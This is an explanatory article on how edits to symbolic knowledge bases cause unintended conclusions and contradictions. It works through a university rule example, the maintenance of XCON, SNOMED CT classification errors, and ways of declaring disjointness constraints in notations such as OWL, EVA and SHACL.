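# Changing a symbolic knowledge base safely: why small edits alter its conclusions, and how to check a new rule for contradictions

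## Rules, facts and what counts as a contradiction

A symbolic knowledge base is a set of facts and rules, written by people in a formal language, from which a program draws conclusions. The approach became widely known through the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied hand-written rules to tasks such as medical diagnosis. It is still used in ontologies (knowledge bases that define the concepts of a domain and their relations), access policies and regulations encoded for computers. These knowledge bases keep changing. People usually add a rule with one situation in mind, but the program combines it with any other rules that fit it. A rule that looks correct on its own can therefore lead, after several steps of reasoning, to a conclusion nobody wanted, or to two conclusions that cannot both be true. The practical problem is to find such conclusions before the changed knowledge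 base goes into use.

A rule base is fragile under editing when changing a rule makes previously correct answers wrong, even though the cases are the same. This differs from brittleness, which usually means that a program fails on cases outside the domain its writers intended, as when someone applies a rule base about university members to hospital trainees. Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, addressed editing, and presented a checking program as a first step towards letting users at distant sites of a nationwide network of expert systems make safe local changes. Checks of this sort do little about brittleness.

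### Facts, rules and what follows from them

A fact is a statement about a particular thing, such as "Ada is enrolled". A rule joins one or more conditions to a conclusion, such as "anyone who is a member of the university and is enrolled is a student". The inference engine is the program that applies the rules to the facts. When it finds a rule whose conditions all hold for Ada, it adds the conclusion to her record and searches again, because the new conclusion may complete the conditions of another rule. Some statements are not the conclusion of any rule, so the engine can get them only as input. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, call these statements "findings".

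Eliens (1988), in *Expert Systems as Deductive Systems*, defines the meaning of a knowledge base as everything its rules can produce when applied repeatedly to the initial facts. If the number of possible statements is finite and the rules only add statements, the process stops after at most as many rounds as there are possible statements.

A rule can be read in two ways, as Eliens also points out. It can be a step of inference that takes the program from one state of knowledge to the next, which is close to how most engines work. It can also be a logical implication, a claim about the world that is true or false whether or not any program runs. For the logical reading, *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* (Zhang and Luqi, 1999) applies exact definitions from first-order logic to rule bases. A model of a set of statements is a situation in which all of them are true.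 A statement is a logical consequence of the set if it is true in every model of the set. The set is consistent if it has at least one model and inconsistent if it has none. Zhang and Luqi admit that these definitions fit rule bases only approximately, since rules in working systems often behave like commands that change the contents of memory.

A static check examines the rules themselves, without running them on a case. A test, or a run-time tool such as a record of the rules that fired, needs a case and can reveal only what happens in that case. Preece and colleagues put static checking between writing the rules and testing them. They think it cannot replace testing but removes many errors beforehand. They do not expect people to check a large rule base reliably by eye.

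### Four rules about a university, and a fifth

Five rules about one person's standing at a university are enough to show the difficulties. Preece and colleagues list them together, but suppose that the first four are already in use and someone proposes the fifth.

1. UniversityMember and Enrolled give Student.
2. Student without a BSc gives Undergraduate.
3. Student with a BSc gives GraduateStudent.
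4. Enrolled without a BSc gives Undergraduate.
5. (Proposed) UniversityMember and Teacher give Staff.

Membership, enrolment, teaching and the BSc are findings. The rules come with two constraints, which are declarations that certain statements must not all be true at once. One forbids being both Student and Staff. The other forbids being Enrolled without being a UniversityMember, which limits the inputs that can occur. People who know the university have to supply both constraints, because a program can't tell from the word "Staff" that it excludes "Student".

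| Person | Findings | Conclusions from rules 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | member, enrolled, no BSc, does not teach | Student, Undergraduate |
| Ben | member, not enrolled, BSc, teaches | Staff |
| Cara | member, enrolled, BSc, teaches | Student, GraduateStudent, Staff |

For Cara, the engine needs two rounds. In the first, rule 1 adds Student and rule 5 adds Staff. In the second, Student and the BSc together trigger rule 3. The resulting set of facts contains the forbidden pair.

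Four yes-or-no findings give sixteen combinations, and the constraint on enrolment excludes four. Only two of the remaining twelve produce the clash, and they cover enrolled teachers with a BSc and enrolled teachers without one. Whoever wrote rule 5 was presumably thinking of someone like Ben, and testing the rule on Ben gives the right answer.

### Consistent until the wrong person turns up

By the definition above, the five rules and two constraints are consistent. If someone is not a member, is not enrolled and does not teach, no rule has its conditions met and neither constraint is violated, so this situation is a model.

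Zhang and Luqi reduce the point to two rules, "P gives Q" and "P gives not-Q". Both rules can hold at once, despite their opposite conclusions, because an implication fails only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. "P gives Q" fails when P is true and Q is false, and "P gives not-Q" fails when P and Q are both true. Neither rule fails when P is false, so every situation in which P is false is a model of the pair. Together the rules are equivalent to the claim that P is false, so asserting P as well leaves no model.

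In the university knowledge base, rules 1 and 5 and the ban on being both Student and Staff likewise imply that no member is both enrolled and a teacher. The other constraint requires every enrolled person to be a member, so no enrolled person teaches. Adding rule 5 made this a consequence of the knowledge base, even though nobody wrote it down and an engine that only runs rules from conditions to conclusions will never output it.

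The knowledge base becomes outright inconsistent when Cara's findings are added as facts, because no situation makes those facts, the rules and the constraints all true. Rules can also be inconsistent without any facts, if together they rule out every possible situation. For example, the earlier pair of rules can both be true only if P is false. Adding "not-P gives R" and "not-P gives not-R" would also require P to be true, so the four rules are inconsistent.

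Rule 5 introduces a potential contradiction. The rules are consistent on their own, but for some permitted input they lead to conclusions that cannot both hold. Williamson and Dahl (1993), in *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations*, formalize this as an input that satisfies the constraints and from which the engine can infer two conclusions that cannot both be true. The conclusions need not contain the word "not". In one of their examples, one rule sets a value to 1 when a measurement passes 50, and another sets the same value to 2 when the measurement passes 100. Each rule has a further condition, and any input above 100 that meets both conditions produces the contradiction. Williamson and Dahl call such a knowledge base "inconsistent", while Preece and colleagues call it "ambivalent". The same five rules can therefore be called consistent in one paper and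 inconsistent in another, even though the rules behave the same way.

Rules that are consistent with the facts currently on file can become inconsistent when a new fact is added. Zhang and Luqi construct an example of five rules and three facts that have no model together, but do have one when a fact is removed. They call this consistency temporary because it lasts only until the missing fact is added. A maintainer needs the rules to be consistent in every state that legitimate facts could produce, and the set of legitimate facts may itself change over time.

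Whether a rule causes a clash therefore depends on which inputs the constraints permit. If the university bars enrolled people from teaching, a constraint against being both Enrolled and Teacher would make Cara an impossible input, and rule 5 would cause no clash. If the university employs its graduate students as teachers, Cara is an ordinary case, and the constraint that separates Student from Staff may be wrong.

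A rule can pass all of these checks and still be false. Suppose the university hires some lecturers through an outside agency, makes them members, and does not count them as staff. Rule 5 would still label them Staff, without violating any constraint or contradicting any other conclusion. The handbook chapter *Validating Underlying Knowledge* distinguishes logical consistency from semantic consistency, which requires the facts, rules and conclusions to be true for the intended application. It gives the example of Euclidean and spherical geometry. Both are free of contradiction, but everyday life calls for Euclidean geometry and long-distance navigation for spherical geometry. A navigator cannot choose between them just by comparing their axioms. Similarly, comparing rules will not reveal the problem with the agency lecturers, so someone who knows how the university hires has to notice it.

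### What a contradiction does to the other conclusions

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a contradiction implies every statement. For example, Cara's record contains both Student and Staff. The constraint implies that a student is not on the staff, so Cara both is and is not on the staff. Because she is on the staff, "Cara is on the staff or the library is on fire" is true, since an "or" statement needs only one true part. But she is also not on the staff, so the other part must be true and the library is on fire.

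The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) calls a logic with this property explosive and credits the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician. The same result follows more quickly from the definition of consequence, because an inconsistent set has no models and therefore none in which the library is not on fire. Logicians have since developed paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, partly for use in computing. Typing errors and multiple sources introduce conflicts into large stores of information. No general algorithm recognises every logical falsehood, so some conflicts may stay hidden and generate spurious answers.

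Many rule engines would not conclude that the library is burning, because they apply only the rules in the rule base, and none of those rules introduces an "or". For Cara, such an engine reports Student, GraduateStudent and Staff, then stops. The contradiction doesn't spread to unrelated conclusions, which also makes it easy to overlook. A payroll program that reads the list finds Staff, a fees program finds Student, and both continue running.

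In other engines, such as those for the rule languages Zhang and Luqi have in mind, a rule that concludes not-D removes D from working memory. If one rule is ready to conclude D and another to conclude not-D, D remains only if its rule fires last. The output shows no sign of a conflict in either case.

In some engines, people contradict their own rules on purpose. EMYCIN, a general-purpose engine derived from the medical program MYCIN, attaches degrees of certainty to its conclusions and allows contradictory rules to cancel one another. The University of Texas at Austin's *Contradictions* describes a program for diagnosing unexplained fevers that received the case of a 17-year-old with a persistent high fever, headache and cardiac symptoms. It rated lung cancer at 0.81 and the correct diagnosis, endocarditis (an inflammation of the heart's lining), at 0.7. The physician advising the project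 said that lung cancer fitted the symptoms but that patients so young never get it. One remedy is to add a rule that counts against certain cancers in young patients. That rule opposes an existing one because it states an exception. A static check that reports opposed conclusions would flag this pair too, so flagged rules need review, but their author may well decide to keep them.

### Monotonic reasoning and negation as failure

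Reasoning is monotonic if whatever follows from a set of statements also follows from any larger set that contains it, so new information never removes a conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Non-monotonic Logic*, 2001). In a monotonic engine, once membership, enrolment and teaching have produced the forbidden pair, no further finding about Cara can remove it. Negation as failure breaks this property because it lets a program treat a statement as false if every possible proof of it fails (Clark, *Negation as Failure*, 1978). A travel agent reasons in much the same way in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia. The database lists no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk, so the agent tells the client that there is none. Adding such a flight to the database would overturn that answer.

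The choice affects even the four old rules. Suppose Ada is an enrolled member and the field for her degrees is blank. Under negation as failure, the blank counts as "without a BSc", so the engine concludes Undergraduate. If someone later enters a BSc, the engine replaces Undergraduate with GraduateStudent. Under standard negation, which Williamson and Dahl assume, the blank triggers none of rules 2, 3 and 4, so Ada is only a Student until someone enters the information. The university example uses monotonic reasoning, as Preece and colleagues do, with standard negation, so "without a BSc" means that the person is recorded in the input as having no BSc.

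## Why one edited rule changes conclusions elsewhere

In most programming languages, code runs because other code calls it by name, so a programmer can look up the callers before changing it. A rule has no callers to look up, because it fires whenever its conditions hold, whatever made them hold. The inference engine will combine any rules that share a term, even if they were written ten years apart by people who never met.

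### Edits that travel along a chain

Suppose the university gives library cards to anyone the knowledge base labels Student, and wants exchange visitors to have them too. Someone adds a rule to the four old ones: "UniversityMember and ExchangeVisitor give Student". Visitors now get cards, but rules 2 and 3 also have Student among their conditions, so a visitor with a BSc becomes a GraduateStudent and a visitor without one becomes an Undergraduate. If a further rule assigns a thesis supervisor to every graduate student, people on a three-month stay get supervisors too. The rules that produced these conclusions haven't changed, and each is still correct for the people its author had in mind.

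Narrowing a rule also affects conclusions further down the chain. Suppose the university decides that only full-time study makes someone a student, and a maintainer adds the condition FullTime to rule 1. Dan, who studies part-time and has a BSc, stops being a Student and therefore stops being a GraduateStudent. Eve, who studies part-time and has no BSc, stops being a Student but remains an Undergraduate, because rule 4 ("Enrolled without a BSc gives Undergraduate") does not mention Student.

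Before the edit, rule 4 made no difference to anyone. Every permitted input that contains Enrolled also contains UniversityMember, so rule 1 made each enrolled person a Student, and rule 2 made those without a BSc Undergraduates. The university had stored one piece of knowledge in two places, and the maintainer edited one of them. Preece and colleagues call such a rule redundant and give an example with a longer detour:

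- Professor gives PhD.
- PhD gives BSc.
- BSc gives Graduate.
- Professor gives Graduate.

The fourth rule follows from the other three. Its author may have added it as a shortcut to make the program faster, which Preece and colleagues accept can be a good reason to keep it, but it can cause trouble later. If the university appoints a novelist with no degree as a professor, a maintainer may delete the first rule and check that the program no longer concludes that the novelist has a PhD. The program will still conclude from the shortcut that the novelist is a Graduate. Testing the old version would not have exposed the duplicate, because a redundant rule, by definition, doesn't change any final answer.

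A misspelling can also break a chain of rules without any warning. Preece and colleagues give the example "Teacher and Tenured give Profesor", which is missing a letter. The engine accepts any word as a conclusion, so it reports no error. It concludes that tenured teachers are Profesors, but no other rule mentions that word, so the PhD, the BSc and Graduate disappear from their records. A checking program can catch the mistake if the developers have declared which conclusions are final results, because Profesor is neither on that list nor in the conditions of any rule. If the misspelling is in a condition instead ("Profesor gives PhD"), no rule concludes Profesor, so it counts as a finding, and a program that asks users for missing findings will ask them whether the person is a Profesor.

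A term can change its meaning without any change to its spelling or to the rules that use it. Rule 5 ("UniversityMember and Teacher give Staff") might work for years because the Teacher entries come from the payroll list of lecturers. If the registrar then starts marking students who lead seminars as Teacher too, the program begins to label those students Staff. Comparing the old and new text of the rules would show no differences.

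### Conclusions that rest on a gap in the record

In all the examples so far, adding a rule only added conclusions, and deleting or narrowing a rule only removed them. Negation as failure ends that regularity. Suppose the university switches to an engine that uses it, so that a newly entered BSc stops Ada from being an Undergraduate. The BSc need not come from a person at a keyboard, because a rule can supply it too. Take these three:

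- Student not known to have a BSc gives Undergraduate.
- Student not known to be an Undergraduate gives ResearchLibraryAccess.
- (New) PhD gives BSc.

Farah is a student whose record lists a PhD and no other degree. Under the two old rules, Farah is an Undergraduate and cannot use the research library. The new rule adds a BSc, so Farah is no longer an Undergraduate and can use the library. Whoever wrote the rule may only have wanted to fill in missing degrees.

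Farah's record improved, but the same inference path can also lead from a missing fact to a false one. With "Profesor" in the rule base, the engine no longer derives a BSc for tenured teachers. If one of them enrols as a student and nobody has entered the degree by hand, the engine concludes that they are an Undergraduate.

Edits can also go wrong through the order in which the engine tries its rules. Some rule bases contain a specific rule and a general one for the same question, and the engine stops at the first that fits:

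- Student with a BSc may borrow twenty books.
- Student may borrow ten books.

The general rule works as a default. Now the library adds "Student who pays fees by instalment may borrow five books" at the top of the file. The rule's author was thinking of undergraduates, but the rule also cuts the limit for graduate students who pay by instalment from twenty books to five. If the new rule were at the bottom of the file, it would never fire. Preece and colleagues want a checking program to report such pairs of rules even when the author intended them, because the reliance on order may not be documented, and an engine that applies the rules in a different order would give different answers.

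Other engines rank the rules that are ready to fire, for example by how recently the matching facts were added or by how many conditions each rule has. In an engine that favors rules with more conditions, a maintainer who adds a condition to make a rule more cautious also raises its priority. The rule then applies in fewer cases, but when it does apply, the engine chooses it over other rules more often.

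### A rule that leaves the program with no answer

When conclusions depend on the absence of other conclusions, it is no longer obvious what a set of rules implies, because the engine may not yet have reached the conclusion whose absence it relies on. In 1988 the computer scientists Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed a definition that does not depend on the order of work. A stable model is a set of statements that the rules reproduce exactly when the set itself decides what is absent. To test a candidate set, one proceeds as follows:

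1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not known X" for some X in the candidate.
2. Strike out the "not known" conditions in the remaining rules, since the candidate contains none of the statements they mention.
3. Apply the stripped rules to the facts until nothing new appears.
4. Compare the result with the candidate. If they are identical, the candidate is a stable model.

For example, a knowledge base might contain the fact that Ada is a Student and the rule "Student not known to have a BSc gives Undergraduate". The candidate {Student, Undergraduate} passes because it does not contain BSc, so the rule stays and produces Undergraduate. The candidate {Student} fails because the rule adds Undergraduate to it. The candidate {Student, BSc} also fails, because step 1 deletes the rule and nothing produces BSc. The only stable model is therefore {Student, Undergraduate}, as expected.

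A rule of the form "p if not p" concludes p when p is not known. Suppose no fact or other rule supplies p. If the candidate lacks p, step 1 keeps the rule, which then produces p. If the candidate contains p, step 1 deletes the rule, and nothing produces p. Neither candidate is stable, so the program has no stable model, however many other rules it contains. In standard logic the same sentence would be harmless, since "if p is false, then p is true" just means that p is true. An engine that works backwards from questions, as Prolog engines do, could run forever, because proving p would require first failing to prove p.

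Few people would write "p if not p" by accident. They can write it in instalments:

- Enrolled and not known to be Staff give Student.
- Student and Teacher give TeachingAssistant.
- TeachingAssistant gives Staff.

Each rule is plausible as university policy. Cara is enrolled and teaches. If the candidate lacks Staff for her, the first rule makes her a Student, the second makes her a TeachingAssistant, and the third adds Staff. If the candidate contains Staff, step 1 deletes the first rule, and the other two can't derive Staff without it. So no candidate works for Cara, and because a stable model has to cover every record, the program has no answer about Ada or Ben either. The first two rules may have run without trouble for years before someone added the third.

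Programmers also use this effect deliberately. If p occurs nowhere else, the rule "p if Student and Staff and not p" removes every stable model in which somebody is both a student and on the staff, and leaves the others unchanged. The effect is harmful when someone writes such a rule without knowing that it forbids anything.

### XCON and the order hidden in its conditions

Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule base called XCON to work out how the parts of a customer's computer order fit together, including the cabinets and cables. It began as R1, a research program by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, and had about 750 rules when Digital received it in 1980. Digital estimated that it saved around $40 million a year in the cost of mistakes, according to the University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway,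 Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed each year, or roughly sixty a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but changing it was becoming steadily harder.

The rate of change mostly reflects how often Digital changed its products, so it does not prove that the rules were fragile. But such frequent changes gave the mechanisms described above many chances to operate, and the way XCON's developers wrote the rules made those mechanisms hard to see.

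The Auckland notes give one XCON rule in approximate English. The rule mounts a type of disk drive called the RL02 in a cabinet, and has fourteen conditions and five actions. Some conditions concern hardware, such as whether the top space in the cabinet is free. Six others control when the rule may fire. One limits it to the stage at which XCON mounts equipment in containers. Two prevent it from repeating work it has already done. Another gives priority to drives whose controllers are closest to the processor, and another delays the rule until a different kind of cabinet has no disk space left. The sixth requires all drives on a different connection, the IDC bus, to be configured already.

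The IDC condition is there to make XCON handle one group of drives before another, though without its comment it reads like a statement about hardware. If Digital had brought out a new drive for the IDC bus and nobody had yet written the rule to place it, then on any order with both the new drive and an RL02, the new drive would have stayed unconfigured and the RL02 rule could never have fired. A maintainer looking into the missing RL02 would have found nothing wrong with any rule about RL02 drives. The condition also tests for the absence of something, so it has the same weakness as any conclusion based on missing information.

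The rule's actions create further dependencies. They mark the drive as configured and the cabinet space as used, and other rules test those marks. They also set the type and quantity of cable, but other rules determine its length. Anyone changing how XCON places a drive therefore has to know which later rules rely on the marks, and the rule itself does not list them.

Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, whose name stands for "R1's implicit made explicit". Much of what R1 had left implicit was the order of work. In RIME, developers divided the task into named problem spaces and gave each rule a declared role, such as proposing an operation, rejecting one or carrying one out. RIME then sequenced those roles, so developers had less need to encode the order implicitly in the rules' conditions. Digital also split the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise. Wright,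 Weixelbaum and colleagues explain in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain.

Soloway and colleagues assessed whether RIME could make XCON easier to maintain while Digital was still writing the new version in it. They could judge whether the language addressed the known difficulties, but they could not compare years of real changes to the old and new versions, or count how often a change in one place broke something in another, because the new version had no such history. The 1987 evaluation is therefore good evidence that Digital saw a serious maintenance problem, but much weaker evidence that RIME solved it. The rule base kept growing, reaching 10,129 rules by September 1988 according to the Auckland notes.

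### SNOMED CT and the foot in the abdomen

SNOMED CT is an international terminology for coding diagnoses, procedures and body parts in medical records. Researchers also depend on it. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype* notes that the largest observational health data network in the world uses it as the standard for diagnoses. A search for patients with heart disease should return everyone whose diagnosis falls under heart disease in the SNOMED hierarchy, so a misplaced concept wrongly adds patients to the results or leaves them out.

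A program called a classifier works out which concepts fall under which others in that hierarchy, using definitions that people write in a description logic, one of a family of restricted logics designed for this purpose. In *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, Baader, Schulz and colleagues present this as an advantage over placing concepts by hand, which is prone to error, and report that the fastest classifiers process the whole terminology in under a minute. But because the classifier positions concepts according to their definitions, changing one definition can also move concepts that nobody has edited.

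Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011), in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, audited the result for two practical applications. They examined the hierarchies above and below the concepts in the Core Problem List Subset, which covers a large share of everyday use. For each anomaly, they asked whether it was a simple local mistake, a wrong conclusion that the classifier had drawn from a mistake elsewhere, or a fault in the general patterns used to write SNOMED. They then tested their diagnosis by changing the suspected cause, running the classifier again, and checking that the change had the intended effects and no others.

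They found major problems in how SNOMED CT represented some of the most common conditions in medicine. It classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, failed to classify myocardial infarction (a heart attack) as ischaemic heart disease, and put the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. Some errors, including the one for myocardial infarction, came from incomplete definitions. Others arose because SNOMED CT treated similar things differently, as with the complications of high blood pressure, or failed to separate a body structure from its function. Vague concept names and the locations of diseases that affect the whole body also caused problems.

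Most of the problems were systematic, and in many cases the auditors needed a classifier to find and correct the cause. The audit is the strongest evidence here that distant effects occur in practice, because Rector and colleagues changed the cause and saw the remote conclusion change. It is poor evidence of how common such errors are. The auditors called it a preliminary "experiment of opportunity". They spent less than three person-months on it, did not search exhaustively, and chose the material for two applications, so it gives no error rate for SNOMED CT as a whole.

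One of the patterns at fault concerns parts and wholes. Doctors usually count a disease of a part as a disease of the whole, so a diseased heart valve is heart disease, and a repair of the retina is an eye operation. Amputation is different, as Seyed, Rector and colleagues point out in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*. Amputating a finger is an operation on the hand but not an amputation of the hand.

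The description logic behind SNOMED CT could not express that a part of a part is a part of the whole. Its authors got round this with three concepts for each body part. "Entire hand" covers only whole hands. "Part of hand" covers fingers, palms and anything else that is less than the whole. "Hand structure" covers both. The classifier can then reach the upper limb from the finger by a series of "is a kind of" steps:

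1. An entire finger is a finger structure.
2. A finger structure is a part of a hand.
3. A part of a hand is a hand structure.
4. A hand structure is a part of an upper limb.
5. A part of an upper limb is an upper-limb structure.

Authors should link an injury to the structure concept and an amputation to the entire concept. "Injury to upper limb" then means an injury located in some upper-limb structure, and the five steps correctly classify finger injuries under it. "Amputation of upper limb" means an amputation located in an entire upper limb. The steps never lead from an entire finger to an entire upper limb, so finger amputations are not classified under it.

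Suppose an author links "amputation of upper limb" to upper-limb structure by mistake. The five steps make an entire finger an upper-limb structure, so the classifier files every finger amputation under amputation of the upper limb, even though the author edited only the upper-limb concept. It does the same with hand amputations. The same mistake in the definition of finger amputation wouldn't affect what counts as an upper-limb amputation, but it would make removing a fingertip count as amputating a finger. None of this produces a contradiction, because these definitions don't forbid a finger amputation from being an upper-limb amputation.

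Baader and colleagues cite this error as an example of how much discipline the three-concept method requires. Seyed and colleagues found that SNOMED followed the method only in part. It did not have all three concepts for every body part, and it did not state that "entire" and "part" exclude each other, although the method assumes they do. *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008) had already reported that SNOMED's hierarchy mixed "is a kind of" with other relations, mostly "part of".

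Baader and colleagues proposed a slightly richer logic with two kinds of location. An ordinary location passes from a part to the whole, so an injury located in the finger is also located in the hand. An exact location, which would be used for amputations, does not. This logic needs no "structure" or "part" concepts, and the classifier runs faster without them. But other definitions already used those concepts, so the researchers had to add them back for compatibility. The classifier could then still infer that a finger structure is a hand structure, but no longer that it is a part of a hand.

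Adding the rule that a part of a proper part is a proper part, where "proper" means less than the whole, restores the conclusion. But together with the rule that every proper part is a part, it creates a circular dependency that OWL 2, the standard web ontology language, forbids. Tools that follow the standard would reject the entire knowledge base because of this one rule, even though the rule is correct. Baader and colleagues' own program accepted the knowledge base.

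### What SNOMED has changed since

SNOMED CT still has the three concepts for each body part, but it now defines them through explicit part-whole relations. *What is the abdomen?* (Brown, Gao and Clunie, 2021) gives the example of the liver, where "liver structure" means all or part of an entire liver and "liver part" means a proper part of one. The classifier derives the anatomical hierarchy from such definitions. Under the paper's principle for organs that cross a boundary, one structure may fall under another only if it lies entirely inside it. The arch of the aorta can therefore count as a structure of the chest, but the whole aorta cannot, because its lower section runs through the abdomen. The definitions and this principle guard against errors in the anatomy itself, but they would not stop an author from linking an amputation to "upper-limb structure", which still includes fingers.

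Brown and colleagues also tried to settle what "abdomen" means, starting from the January 2019 release. They list seven meanings in ordinary use, only some of which include the pelvis. They rewrote the concepts for the region, ran the classifier over the diseases and procedures that depend on them, corrected what looked wrong, and repeated these steps with smaller and smaller changes.

After SNOMED released the first changes, Clunie, then an outside expert, pointed out that they did not work well for some CT and MRI scans. Radiologists who order a scan of the abdomen usually mean a full slice through the body, including the back but not the pelvis. The new anatomy had no concept for this, so the team added a further set of cross-sectional regions and reviewed the dependent diseases and procedures again. This second review found concepts missing from the new regions and others included by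 mistake. Although the classifier had drawn the right conclusions from the definitions it had, and the team had carefully reviewed the effects of its edit, the team still missed a group of users who meant something else by "abdomen".

SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Education Editorial Guide*, which follows the editorial rules of January 2026, has separate concepts for the abdominal cavity with and without the pelvic cavity. It also says that arteries, veins and nerves should be treated somewhat differently from other organs because they branch across several regions of the body. This guidance is directly relevant to the misplaced arteries of the foot, but repeating the 2011 audit on a current release would provide stronger evidence. Researchers have continued to report errors. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* takes its list of error types from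 studies published between 2006 and 2025, including some too recent for earlier reviews to cover.

### Why some developers find rules easier to edit

Wright and colleagues gave a much more favourable verdict in 1993, based on their experience at the telephone company AT&T. Their program PROSE configured switching and transmission equipment, and some of the products changed almost as fast as Digital's. Before PROSE, the problem of knowledge stored twice arose without any rule base, because employees copied product information from the engineering drawings into paper ordering guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which then went out of date.

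PROSE kept the product knowledge in one place and in declarative form, meaning that its developers stated what must be true of a valid product and left the procedure to the engine. One type of shelf, for example, has seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, interface and monitoring, so the number of interface packs can be at most seven minus the number of monitoring packs. PROSE used this same statement to generate configurations and to check those that customers had drawn up. If AT&T had added an eighth slot, a maintainer could have updated both uses by changing one number. In ordinary code, the maintainer might have had to find and change that number in separate pricing, ordering and checking programs.

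Wright and colleagues compare C-Classic's consistency checks to the type checks of a strict programming language, which catch many mistakes before the program runs. Product experts could also read the rules with a little help and point out errors. These are the builders' own impressions, reported without a count of edits that went wrong. Part of their success may come from C-Classic's lack of negation and "or". Without these, the builders couldn't write most of the rules whose conclusions depend on a fact being missing from the record, although they could add tests written in the programming language C.

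*Evaluating Dependencies in Fact Editing for Language Models* (Li, Arous and colleagues, 2023) compares symbolic knowledge bases with the knowledge inside large language models. Suppose a knowledge base records Steve Jobs as Apple's chief executive, and a rule says that a company's chief executive works for that company. If someone replaces Jobs with Tim Cook, the program also updates Cook's employer to Apple and leaves the entry for Tesla's chief executive unchanged. A language model stores what it has learned across many connected numerical settings, with no explicit record of which facts depend on which. Changing one fact can alter unrelated facts without updating those that follow from it.

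To measure this, Li and colleagues built 1,106 small test sets, each with 29 facts, one if-then rule and 12 consequences of that rule. They first taught a model the facts, then edited some of them and asked about the rest. For example, after an edit changed Franklin's home city from New York to London, the model should have placed Franklin in the United Kingdom. The editing methods tested, which date from 2023 and change what a model has stored, had limited success with the consequences and were sensitive to how a question was worded. The experiment did not measure how well a current model reasons when given the new fact and the rule as text.

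Li and colleagues have in mind an edit that replaces one fact while the rules stay fixed and correct. They want the change to propagate automatically, because every consequence of the fact should change with it. Wright and colleagues have in mind routine updates to product data in a language with few ways to go wrong. The difficulties with XCON and SNOMED CT came from edits to rules whose conditions carried a hidden order, and to concepts on which many definitions depended. There the program propagated the change just as reliably, including to places where the person making the edit did not want it. The two experiences are compatible, and they fit a survey in which developers called rule bases easy to change but hard to debug.

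Rule 5 is a mild edit by these standards. The university's engine reasons monotonically, so adding a rule cannot remove any conclusion. None of the four old rules has Staff among its conditions, so the new conclusion cannot trigger another. Rule 5 can only add the label Staff to people who teach. The program can detect the conflict in Cara's case only because somebody wrote down that a person may not be both Student and Staff.

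## Stating which conclusions may not occur together

Without the constraint that nobody can be both Student and Staff, rule 5 would pass every consistency check, for Cara and for everyone else. None of the five rules concludes that something is false, and an implication with a true conclusion always holds. For any permitted findings, Student, Undergraduate, GraduateStudent and Staff can therefore all be true at once without breaking a rule. The other constraint restricts only the input, so these conclusions cannot violate it. A checking program would also accept a sixth rule that made every student a professor.

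Without help, a program can recognise only the contradiction between a statement and its own negation, such as "Staff" and "not Staff". People who know the domain have to declare which other conclusions may not occur together. Preece and colleagues don't expect them to think of everything in advance, since a round of checking often shows that more declarations are needed. Rule 5 adds only one new conclusion, Staff, so someone only has to identify which existing conclusions cannot apply to a member of staff.

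### The same ban in five notations

Preece and colleagues call a forbidden combination an impermissible set. EVA, a checking program from Lockheed, has an INCOMPATIBLE statement for declaring one, written in a separate language because many rule languages cannot express such a ban. In OWL, the web ontology language, the author declares two classes disjoint, meaning they share no members. *Epistemic Logic Programs* (2023) explains that a constraint in a logic program is a rule with conditions but no conclusion. SHACL is a language for testing data, and its tests are called shapes. The table leaves out name prefixes.

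| Notation | Ban on being both Student and Staff | Effect if Cara has both labels |
|---|---|---|
| Impermissible set | `{Student, Staff}` | A checking program warns that the rules can produce the pair |
| EVA | `INCOMPATIBLE(Student, Staff)` | The same |
| OWL | `Student owl:disjointWith Staff` | The whole knowledge base is inconsistent |
| Logic program | `:- student(X), staff(X).` | The program has no stable model, so no answer about anyone |
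| SHACL | `sh:targetClass Student ; sh:not [ sh:class Staff ]` | A report lists Cara's record |

The logic-program version has the same effect as the earlier rule "p if Student and Staff and not p". *DES* points out that adding such a constraint never creates a new answer. It may, however, remove the program's last one.

When a list has three or more items, the combinations it forbids depend on the notation. `INCOMPATIBLE(Student, Staff, Visitor)` forbids only the combination of all three, so someone who is both Student and Staff passes. OWL's declaration for a list of disjoint classes forbids every pair in it. So does the "xor" constraint that Paschke's *Verification, Validation and Integrity of Distributed and Interchanged Rule Based Policies* proposes for company policies and contracts. A maintainer who copies a list from one notation to another can change what it forbids without noticing.

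Paschke wants the program to test these constraints after every update. Paschke also includes an "or" constraint, which requires at least one of the listed conclusions to hold. An "or" constraint on Student and Staff would expose a gap in the university's rules, which give no status to a retired professor who is still a member but neither enrols nor teaches.

### An OWL statement that looks like a test

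Suppose a maintainer wants the program to reject students who appear in the records as teachers, and writes in OWL that whatever teaches is Staff (`teaches rdfs:domain Staff`). To a programmer this looks like a type check, but in OWL it is a rule of inference:

1. Cara's record lists Student and an entry saying that Cara teaches Logic 101.
2. The domain axiom, as OWL users call such a statement, adds that Cara is Staff.
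3. Nothing prevents a student from being Staff, so the knowledge base remains consistent and Cara has both labels.
4. If someone declares Student and Staff disjoint, no situation can make all these statements true, and the knowledge base becomes inconsistent.

The domain axiom is rule 5 in another notation, apart from the membership condition. It can't reject anyone on its own. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) states that classes can share members until someone explicitly declares them disjoint. To train a language model to recognise inconsistent ontologies, *GLaMoR* (2025) produced some from this same pattern. It gave a property with a declared domain to an individual from a class disjoint with that domain.

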